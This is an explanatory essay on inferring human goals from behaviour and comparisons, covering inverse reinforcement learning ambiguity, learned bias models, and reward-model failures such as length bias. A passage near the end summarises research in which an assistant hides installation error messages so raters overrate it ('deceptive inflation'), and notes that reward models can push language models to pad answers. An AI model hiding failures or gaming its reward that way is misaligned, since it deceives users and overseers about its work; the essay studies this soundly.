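Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so every explanation has almost the same complexity as its opposite. If c is the length of the longest of these added instructions, the degenerate pairs have complexity within c of the minimum, and the complexities of any explanation and its opposite differ by at most c.

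Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three reasons. The first is that a full account of someone's goals and errors includes a great deal of detail about the errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they imply that the person either makes no mistakes or always makes the worst possible one.

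The second reason is that judgements about whether the same behaviour is rational can differ. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently, and in another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that derives goals from behaviour, but they have not found one.

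### Does the result depend on what counts as simple?

Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all its rivals are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, but they define "small" only as what seems intuitively low enough. In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews, one reviewer complained that the submitted version set no upper limit on a similar constant, but still expected the main claim to hold.

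The constant matters because a simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If c is 10 bits, the prior could favour the true explanation over its opposite by about 1,000 to 1, or it could equally favour the opposite. The result depends on which explanation needs the extra minus signs. That depends on whether the language describes goals as rewards to maximise or costs to minimise, not on what the person wants.

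Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the reward-ignoring pair still does well if we also count running time, since following a policy directly takes no longer than planning. The other two degenerate pairs also do well if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that treats the person as having no goals in some situations and as perfectly rational in others.

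A better objection is that the true explanation might be the simplest. The degenerate pairs contain the person's entire policy, which is itself extremely complex. If the shortest program for that policy applies the person's real planner to their real goals, the degenerate pairs have to include both and can't be much simpler than the true explanation. The three reasons for the conjecture show that the true explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour, so the conjecture is much less secure than the theorems. However, the objection requires the brain to contain something like a separate reward function, which is doubtful if behaviour comes from the mess of interacting processes that Christiano describes. Even if the brain does contain one, the opposite explanation remains almost as simple as the true one.

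One might also object that the same argument would undermine physics. We could replace any physical theory with the "law" that exactly the observed events happen, or add invisible angels who push every particle just as general relativity predicts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, replies that choosing the angel theory would do no practical harm, since it makes the same predictions. A wrong goal can do harm, however, because an assistant acts on it. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One account is that they don't really want coffee but can't wake up without it. Another is that they would like heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it. Both accounts can predict the same behaviour, but they imply very different kinds of help.

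### What could break the tie

The theorem applies to people as well as programs. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. For the now-or-later choice, one such assumption is that people tend to pick what they think is better. This rules out the reversed explanation but doesn't settle whether impatience is a mistake.

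We could instead look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she probably will because of the cards, or she may want to please Bob by losing and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would give us evidence beyond her behaviour, because programs that work differently can behave the same way. But we would have to know what the program's variables stand for, and for a human Alice we would have to know the same about her brain.

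Asking people what they want doesn't show which pair of human model and reward function is right, because a person's complete policy already includes their answers. If we model the person as perfectly rational, we can explain "I wish I exercised more" as something they benefit from saying, just as we might explain a dishonest politician's promise.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many such assumptions a learner needs. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let it interpret psychology papers and novels as people do, and it could learn the remaining assumptions from those texts. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled in the brain for a learner to separate them from a few examples. Armstrong argues that being influenced by an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having a taste for something.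 A learner might then classify the labelled cases correctly but misclassify new ones. Greater intelligence would not help, because the labels don't determine the right answer.

### Why researchers confuse the two problems

A wrong human model and an ambiguous reward are hard to tell apart, most obviously because more data of the same kind fixes neither. If an inferred reward settles on the wrong value, that alone doesn't show whether the learner's assumptions ruled out the right explanation or the data couldn't distinguish it from others.

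Researchers also call both problems ill-posed. Mathematicians use this term for a problem that has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that changes abruptly when the data change slightly. Ambiguity means more than one solution, while a wrong human model can leave no reward that fits, and either can make the answer unstable. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls IRL "inherently ill-posed" because infinitely many rewards can fit the same behaviour under a known human model. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also called inferring a planner and a reward together ill-posed, and doubted the paper's significance partly because ambiguity in the reward was already well known. But that familiar ambiguity would remain even if the correct planner were known.

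The proofs also connect the two problems, because the theorems about slightly wrong discount factors and transition functions depend on the ambiguity of the reward. Skalse and Abate define robustness so that ambiguity is a special case. If we drop the requirement that the learner's model f differ from the true process g and set f equal to g, their definition of tolerating a wrong model becomes their definition of tolerating ambiguity.

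Hong and colleagues can treat wrong human models and ambiguous rewards as orthogonal problems only because they assume that one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate are right to treat the problems together when several rewards fit. But both teams study a learner that commits to one human model in advance, so neither measures the ambiguity that arises when the human model is not fixed.

Skalse and Abate's definition can describe that ambiguity if we apply it to pairs of a planner p and a reward R. Let F(p, R) = p(R), and put two pairs in the same group if F gives the same behaviour for both. By Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, every group then contains every possible reward. Assuming a particular planner leaves only the rewards that produce the observed behaviour under that planner. This set may be small, but it can exclude the true reward if the planner is wrong. Any assumption about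 how people err therefore reduces ambiguity at the risk of misspecification. Behaviour may similarly fail to distinguish a bias from a difference in environment, since *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a biased user can act exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment.

### A test for telling them apart

To classify an error, we can suppose that the learner has unlimited data of the kind it has been collecting and is told the true human model. If several rewards still fit the data and differ in ways that matter for the decision, the reward is ambiguous. If the true model settles which reward is right, but the learner had not been considering that model, the error was misspecification. If the learner had been considering it, the pair of model and reward was ambiguous, and the next question is whether any new observation could separate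 the pairs that fit equally well. The table applies this test to the now-or-later example.

| What the learner assumes | Does the true model settle the reward? | Was the true model a candidate? | Problem | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor is 0.5; neither reward known | No | Yes | Ambiguous reward | Outside knowledge of one reward |
| Discount factor is 0.9; immediate reward known | Yes | No | Misspecification | A better human model |
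| Discount factor unknown; immediate reward known | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous pair | Choices at another delay |
| Impatience may be a mistake or a preference; immediate reward known | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous pair | An assumption about what counts as a mistake |

A learner can have a wrong human model and an ambiguous reward at the same time. If it wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows neither of the two rewards, telling it the true factor corrects its model, but every pair of rewards of the form (a, 8a − 4) remains possible.

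Nobody can supply the true model of a real person, but a developer can list several plausible models and find all the rewards that fit the person's behaviour under each. If the rewards under a single model lead an assistant to different decisions, a better human model won't be enough. If each model gives a clear decision but the models disagree, as with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 when the immediate reward is known, the decision depends on the human model. Agreement between the models is less informative, because they may all leave out the same human error.

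## Can a model of human error be learned?

A model of human error can be learned in one simple case, the now-or-later example. If a learner knows the immediate reward, it can work out both the person's discount factor, 0.5, and the later reward, x = 4, from choices at delays of one and three steps. About 25 one-step choices are also usually enough to show that the learner that settled on a discount factor of 0.9 and x = 0.69 is wrong. It predicts that the person will pick "later" in 40.5% of these choices, but the true rate is 73.1%.

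A learner that has to estimate the discount factor needs about six times as many choices to estimate x as accurately as a learner that already knows it. With 100 choices at each delay, the standard error of x is about 1.07 for the first learner and 0.44 for the second.

Success also depends on assuming that the person discounts by the same factor at every step, which the data can't confirm. Many people seem to have an extra preference for immediate rewards. If this person halved the value of anything that wasn't immediate, and then discounted by 0.5 a step as before, a later reward of 8 would be worth 2 after one step and 0.5 after three, the same as a reward of 4 without the extra halving. The two explanations make the same predictions at every delay of one step or more, so testing a third delay wouldn't help. The learner would have to offer both rewards immediately, and it would have no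 reason to do so if its models didn't include the extra halving. Since behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors, the learner can only use the data to choose among the errors that the researcher has allowed for.

### Choosing from a list of biases

The simplest model of human error has one parameter, the β of the Boltzmann formula. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* recommends estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, because giving a demonstration can be much harder than answering a comparison and so produces more mistakes. But β describes only how often people err, not in which direction.

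*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used a learner with a longer list of hypotheses, covering people who differed in what they liked, what they believed, how noisy their choices were and whether they discounted hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounters could be naive, expecting to keep their present priorities, or sophisticated, foreseeing that they would give in to temptation.

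For example, suppose a naive person divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *d*. A café worth 9 is seven steps away, and a doughnut shop worth 5 is four steps away in another direction. At the start, the discounted values are 9/8 = 1.125 for the café and 5/5 = 1 for the doughnuts, so the person sets off for the café. The route passes a second branch of the doughnut shop. When that branch is one step away and the café three, the doughnuts are worth 2.5 and the café 2.25, so the person goes in for a doughnut. A learner that knows this discounting rule can infer from the walk that the café is worth between 1.6 and 2 times as much as the doughnuts before discounting, whereas one that assumes random noise would conclude that the person probably prefers doughnuts.

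In one test, a simulated person took three walks, choosing doughnuts twice and a vegetarian café once. The learner estimated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% of them agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so that result is also consistent with an even split. It is weak evidence in any case, because it compares the learner with other people's guesses rather than with a known preference.

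The same behaviour often had several explanations even within this list. A detour that avoided the doughnut shop could mean that the person foresaw the temptation, or that they were heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Human judges offered both explanations, and the learner assigned a probability to each.

### Starting from tasks with known goals

If we already know what someone wants, we can use their behaviour to learn how they err. The driver who believes that jams occur on half of all mornings uses the motorway only about 2% of the time. Suppose we know the driver's rewards: −10 for a clear motorway, −30 for a jammed one and −16 for the side streets. For someone who expects jams with probability q, the motorway's expected reward is 6 − 20q higher than that of the side streets. The driver's choices imply a difference of −4, so q is 0.5. We can then use this belief to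 interpret the driver's choices in a task where we don't know the rewards.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method of this kind. They assumed that people act nearly optimally given fixed but possibly false beliefs about what their actions do. One task with a known reward is not enough to reveal those beliefs, because the learner can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. They therefore used several tasks, and also tried limiting the possible beliefs to outcomes that some available action could actually produce. The method can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

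In a simulated grid, a causal-entropy learner recovered accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs, and failed when it assumed the person's beliefs were correct. Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and a program used those beliefs to help the players land. This study tested assistance and did not check an inferred reward against a true one.

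### Learning the whole planning method

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would do from a map and a reward function. The network's structure resembles repeated Bellman updates, but training can change the calculation to match how a particular person plans.

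The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. It also requires the researcher either to know the rewards in some tasks or to assume that people are close to optimal. In the first case, the learner trains the network on the tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and then searches for the rewards that explain behaviour in the other tasks. In the second, the learner trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

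Shah and colleagues tested both versions on random 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated people. Six had no random noise: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, and two misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version 7,000 of them came with known rewards. The first two columns of results show the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned by using the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the learner correctly predicted the optimal person's moves after the walls had changed.

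| Human model | Reward earned, average of 12 people | Reward earned, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network learned with the rewards, starting from optimality | 86% | 89% | 64% |
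| Network learned with the rewards, without that start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation for a near-optimal person | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Learning the planning method gave better rewards on average than assuming either standard model. Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate network, because the exact calculation earned 98% with the optimal person. But that comparison favours the exact calculation, which has a great advantage only when its human model is roughly right, as it was for that person. Across all 12 people, the exact calculation did worse than either successful version of the learned network, and with two of the noisy people it earned less than 10%.

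The fifth row shows that a learned human model can predict behaviour well and still infer poor rewards. Without the starting assumption of optimality, the learner predicted the optimal person's moves best of these learners, but the rewards it inferred were the worst and almost worthless. Its score was the same for all 12 people, which suggests that the network had learned to predict the behaviour without using the reward. The exact calculation found nearly perfect rewards for the optimal person but predicted only a quarter of their moves, because several moves were often equally good and the exact one was hard to predict.

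### Learning what a driver overlooks

More recent work has returned to psychology for a more detailed account of human error. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans well but considers only some of the objects on the road. The driver notices a set of objects C with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

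V(C) is how well the driver would actually do after planning with only the objects in C in mind, and |C| is the number of those objects, which stands for mental effort. The last term adds a bias λᵢ for each object of type i in C. For example, a negative bias for ice makes a driver likely to overlook icy patches.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid world, with 125 journeys each. The learner knew the driver's reward and had to infer the biases. It recovered the biases for ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. Hitting a parked car lost the driver 100 points, so drivers usually took parked cars into account whatever their bias. Ordinary driving therefore gives little evidence of a bias that high stakes normally override, although that bias might matter where the stakes were less obvious.

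They also applied a standard IRL method to the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice. The method could explain the behaviour by adding a bonus for driving on ice, and it could adjust the discount factor and the amount of noise. But its best fit was noisier than the real driver, sometimes missed the destination and usually crossed only one of the two icy patches that the driver crossed. In this case the poor fit is evidence that the human model is wrong, because no reward the method could choose reproduces the inattentive driver's behaviour.

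In a larger test, the researchers placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The method recovered three attention biases from 80 short drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. But the drivers' biases were artificial and came from the list the learner was considering. The researchers leave inferring biases and rewards together, and testing the method on human behaviour, to future work.

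### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. A driver who has just moved to the city may at first overestimate how common jams are and then learn the true frequency. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from watching such a person without seeing the person's rewards.

If we assume only that a person's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero, an observer can do almost as well as the person by repeating their last action. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, this strategy loses at most 1 more in total than the bound on the person's loss. But the observer can't learn the full reward function because, as with a perfectly optimal person, the choices may not show how much worse the other actions are.

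The observer can learn more by assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and acts on estimates of the rewards that gradually become correct. The observer can then count how often the person has chosen each action and apply the Boltzmann formula in reverse to estimate the rewards. The early choices are misleading, but their share of the record shrinks. If the person's errors add up to at most a fixed multiple of √T over T choices, the observer's average error, like the person's, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, provided no action becomes too rare. For example, a driver whose errors add up to 2√T has an average error of 0.2 over 100 mornings and 0.02 over 10,000.

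This result is useful when the person is new to a task, but it assumes that their estimates eventually become correct, so it does not help with a driver who keeps overestimating the jams for years. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a person with limited reasoning ability would not satisfy the Boltzmann assumption, which requires accurate estimates of every action's value.

### Does a more realistic planner change the reward?

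Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a more realistic human model on real people. Psychologists have found that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. The researchers therefore trained several planners that share one reward function but each plan a different number of steps ahead. Another network weights each planner according to the current state.

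The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched what the person did in episodes left out of training.

| Method | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL method, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several planners, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
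| Several planners, weights depend on the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary with the state improved the predictions, although a program that only copied behaviour still predicted better. The inferred rewards changed much less, and only slightly more than they did between repeated training runs of a single method. In the street task, the new method's rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between runs of a single method. In the highway task, the corresponding figures were about 0.86 and 0.83 to 0.88.

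This could mean that the standard method's assumption about foresight did little harm in these tasks, or that both methods share some other mistake. The researchers compared the two rewards with each other, not with what the participants wanted, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Questionnaires can also help check whether a learned error is real. On the highway, the change in a person's inferred foresight near other cars correlated with self-reported impulsivity (0.42), after controlling for task performance. In the street task, the correlation was −0.25 and not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues explain the opposite signs by the fact that foresight tends to shift in opposite directions in the two tasks, so more impulsive people shift further in both. However, their estimates of the highway shift varied a lot between training runs, so the questionnaires give only tentative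 support.

### Testing a bias by intervening

A learner can also change what the person experiences. Biechy and colleagues study a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results. A biased user misreads some results, recognising a success with probability u and mistaking a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

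ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

A biased user whose options have success rates μ makes choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased user whose options have success rates ν, if both start with the same beliefs and ν are the rates the biased user perceives. Suppose the biased user counts a success as a success with probability u = 0.3, and a failure as a success with probability v = 0.8. Two options that succeed 90% and 20% of the time then seem to succeed 35% and 70% of the time, so the user comes to favour the worse one. From the choices alone, an observer can't distinguish this user from an unbiased user whose options do succeed 35% and 70% of the time and who correctly comes to favour the better one. In simulations with up to 800 choices, every classifier that Biechy and colleagues tried did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of user apart.

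An intervention can distinguish the two users if the bias depends on what they already believe. Someone with confirmation bias tends to dismiss failures of an option they are confident in, so the observer can test for the bias by making that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while the biased user keeps choosing it. In one simulation, 16 forced choices of the failing option distinguished the two types about 95% of the time. If the observer couldn't force the choice and could only make the option fail when the user picked it, the test took 27 rounds. The theorem's guarantee required 260 forced choices.

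These low numbers come from an extreme case, in which the biased user initially noticed fewer than one failure in 3,000. The test also worked for considerably weaker biases, but even 600 rounds were not enough for biases below a certain strength.

Forced failures reveal nothing about a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure. This user sees every forced failure as the matching unbiased user does, so the two keep making identical choices. If the user sometimes mistakes failures for successes, forced failures do make the two users' choices differ, but Biechy and colleagues do not establish how many the observer would need. It is also an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

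### Is this evidence available for real human values?

Known rewards are available mainly in games and paid experiments, where a researcher sets the goal. Using a model of error learned there to infer someone's values elsewhere assumes that the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, for example when landing a simulated spacecraft and when choosing a career. Shah and colleagues call even their milder version of this assumption very strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Checking whether the errors carry over would require knowing what the person wants in the second task, which is what the model is meant to help infer.

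Researchers can observe people in many tasks without knowing their rewards, but then they need to assume something like near-optimal behaviour. This assumption is reasonable when people are finding their way to a café, but it is least reliable for the behaviour that makes a model of error necessary. For Bob, the long-term smoker, it would favour the conclusion that he smokes because he values smoking.

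Interventions are possible, but few people would tolerate 16 failures in a row for a test. Biechy and colleagues say that researchers should never fabricate results, and should test people only with their consent, in low-stakes settings and with evidence the participants can verify. For example, a learner could show our driver a year of real traffic records. But it can't arrange for someone to choose a career or raise a child several times under different conditions.

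Psychology is the most widely available source for a model of human error, because researchers have already studied impatience, attention and planning in many people. Their findings can show which patterns a learner should look for and roughly how strong they are, but not which patterns are errors and which are real preferences.

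## Do these problems arise in reward models trained on human comparisons?

Developers of language models usually learn rewards with a much simpler model of human behaviour than those in the previous section. A rater, who may be a person or another AI system, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, or have it write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

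The usual formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. The rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training method, in which developers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

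The formula models raters as Boltzmann-rational, choosing between two options with β fixed at 1. It assumes that they all share one set of scores and err only at random, more often when two answers are close in value.

### What comparisons reveal if the formula is right

We can reverse the formula to get the gap between two scores from the choice probability:

r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

With unlimited comparisons, a learner can determine the exact difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, but not the overall level of reward for each prompt. It therefore can't determine whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another. This doesn't matter when choosing an answer to a given prompt.

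In tasks with many steps, raters compare sequences of actions, but the learner may need a reward for each step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity depends on which sequences the raters compare. If they can compare any two stretches of behaviour, however short, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete runs from a starting state, their choices can't rule out potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. As before, this shaping doesn't change which policy is best in that environment.

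Comparisons can also remove an ambiguity that demonstrations leave. When a driver chooses a route without knowing whether the motorway is clear or jammed, the choice reveals only the average reward of the two cases. A rater can reveal the difference between them by comparing a clear journey with a jammed one.

Random mistakes are informative in comparisons, as they are in demonstrations. Suppose raters prefer outcome A to B and B to C, and never make mistakes. Their choices reveal only this order, so scores of (3, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1, 0) for A, B and C fit equally well. But an assistant choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C needs to know which scores are right. B is worth 1 under both sets, while the gamble is worth 1.5 under the first and 0.75 under the second. If raters instead made mistakes at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their choices would show which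 set is right, because they would pick A over B 88% of the time under the first and 62% under the second.

Raters who never err could also reveal how much better one option is than another, if they compared gambles as well as certain outcomes. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. For example, if raters picked the worse option 10% of the time however bad it was, their mistakes would not show how much worse it was.

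### Raters who favour longer answers

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always picking the longer answer matches 57.1% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another collection of human choices. Longer answers may often deserve to win, but suppose that raters also have a bias of about this size, so that every extra 100 words makes an answer seem 0.3 better than it is. If one of two equally good answers were 100 words longer, it would win 57% of the time.

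An assistant can answer a question fully in 100 words or pad the answer. Each 100 words of padding wastes the reader's time and lowers the true score by 0.2. The table gives all scores relative to the short answer.

| Length | True score | Score the model converges to | Wins against the short answer, unbiased raters | Wins against the short answer, biased raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 | – | – |
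| 200 words | −0.2 | 0.1 | 45% | 52% |
| 300 words | −0.4 | 0.2 | 40% | 55% |
| 500 words | −0.8 | 0.4 | 31% | 60% |

The learned score is the true score plus 0.3 for every extra 100 words. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this kind of error occurs whenever raters act as if each answer had a fixed bonus unrelated to its value. The Bradley–Terry model can then fit their choices exactly by adding the bonus to the score. Checking its predictions against new labels from the same raters would not reveal the error.

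More labels make the ranking worse. With 100 comparisons between the 100-word and 200-word answers, the short answer wins a majority by luck about 27% of the time, but with 10,000 it practically never does. Training a language model on the learned score would encourage it to keep padding its answers, since the score rises with every added word.

This happens only if the bias is consistently in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may shift what raters prefer, though they have not measured such a shift. They note that effects that vary independently around zero average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains.

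The same votes would fit raters who really want longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the correct effect of length may not be zero. Removing the effect can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones could overcorrect and penalise them.

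### Raters who miss what matters

A fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than a correct one, yet raters who don't notice the error will choose between them almost at random. The Bradley–Terry model then infers that the two answers are almost equally good. Xing represents this with

log(P / (1 − P)) = η + β × (true gap)

where β now measures how much attention the rater pays to what matters in a particular comparison, and η is any lean unrelated to value. If β is the same for every comparison and η is zero, the learned scores are only rescaled. If attention varies, the ranking itself can be wrong even though most raters pick the better answer in every pair.

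Suppose that A is truly better than B, and B better than C. Raters prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. They prefer B to C 88% of the time, because B's advantage over C is obvious. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because raters prefer it to C more often.

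More comparisons of the same kind would only make these scores more precise. Xing proves that without further assumptions about attention and leans, any set of true scores can fit the choice probabilities. Even if β is known and there is no lean, learning takes far more labels when attention is low. Telling which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 labels if β times the gap is 0.1, and at least 32,400 if attention is a tenth as high.

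Uneven attention can produce choices that no single set of scores explains. If one set did explain them all, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to those of A over C. In the example above, the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, but the third is 0.4 instead of 2.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. They made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, and noise would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time. So no single set of scores explains these votes, although the best set comes close. Combining votes from different people and prompts could also cause the inconsistencies. A length bonus like the one above would not cause them.

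Response times might help distinguish a close comparison from one where the rater missed something. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. It is uncertain whether response times would work as well for judging written answers.

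Some raters can't see the relevant facts however hard they look. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the rater, who sees only a log of its actions. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with visible errors −5, a failure with hidden errors −6 and no attempt 0. When the log shows no result, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so the rater values that log at −0.6.

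| What the assistant does | True value | Value the model converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

With unlimited comparisons, the standard method therefore favours whatever looks best to the rater, which here means hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better by making the rater overestimate its work. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the assistant sacrifices real value so that the rater doesn't underestimate its work, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. They prove that if neither the policy that looks best nor the policy that is best is optimal by the other's standard, the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that a given situation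 always looks the same to the rater.

A learner that knows what the rater believes can correct for the silent log, but ambiguity may remain. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two values from the comparisons. A reward that strongly favours success with errors hidden would fit just as well. In four simulated tests in 2024, the standard method never found the best policy. A learner with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that if the correct model leaves no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Like the bound by Hong and colleagues, this result limits the error from a wrong human model when the data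 determine a single answer.

### Biases that affect some labels more than others

Some questions lead people into mistakes they wouldn't otherwise make. In a well-known experiment, most people judged that a woman described as a politically active philosophy graduate was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) deals with such mistakes by giving each label its own β. An AI judge estimates the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and the method lowers β when that probability is high.

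They trained a language model on simulated labels for questions covering 29 biases, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly. With any fixed β, accuracy fell to about 1.7%, but with a separate β for each label it rose to 67.6%.

A different fixed β would only have rescaled the scores. If biased and correct labels have separate values of β, the learned score for a single pair favours the correct answer when the β of the biased labels is less than a third of the β of the correct ones. Collecting more labels in the same three-to-one ratio would not help.

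The method works only if the judge can recognise the mistake. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge supplies the model of human error that the comparisons lack. The researchers had to correct its judgements with 20 labelled examples of each bias. The raters were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real raters make these mistakes.

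### Raters who want different things

A single set of scores can also mislead when every rater judges correctly by their own standards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university and could mention Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. In their example, 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a minor nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grants is therefore worth 1.2 on average. But only 20% of users prefer that the chatbot mention them, so the Bradley–Terry model scores mentioning them at log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, relative to leaving them out.

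With many possible answers and every pair compared equally often, the learned ranking follows the *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. The Borda count gives little weight to how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner that doesn't know who made each choice can't recover the average value, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, if the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the votes would be the same, but the information's average value would be −0.4.

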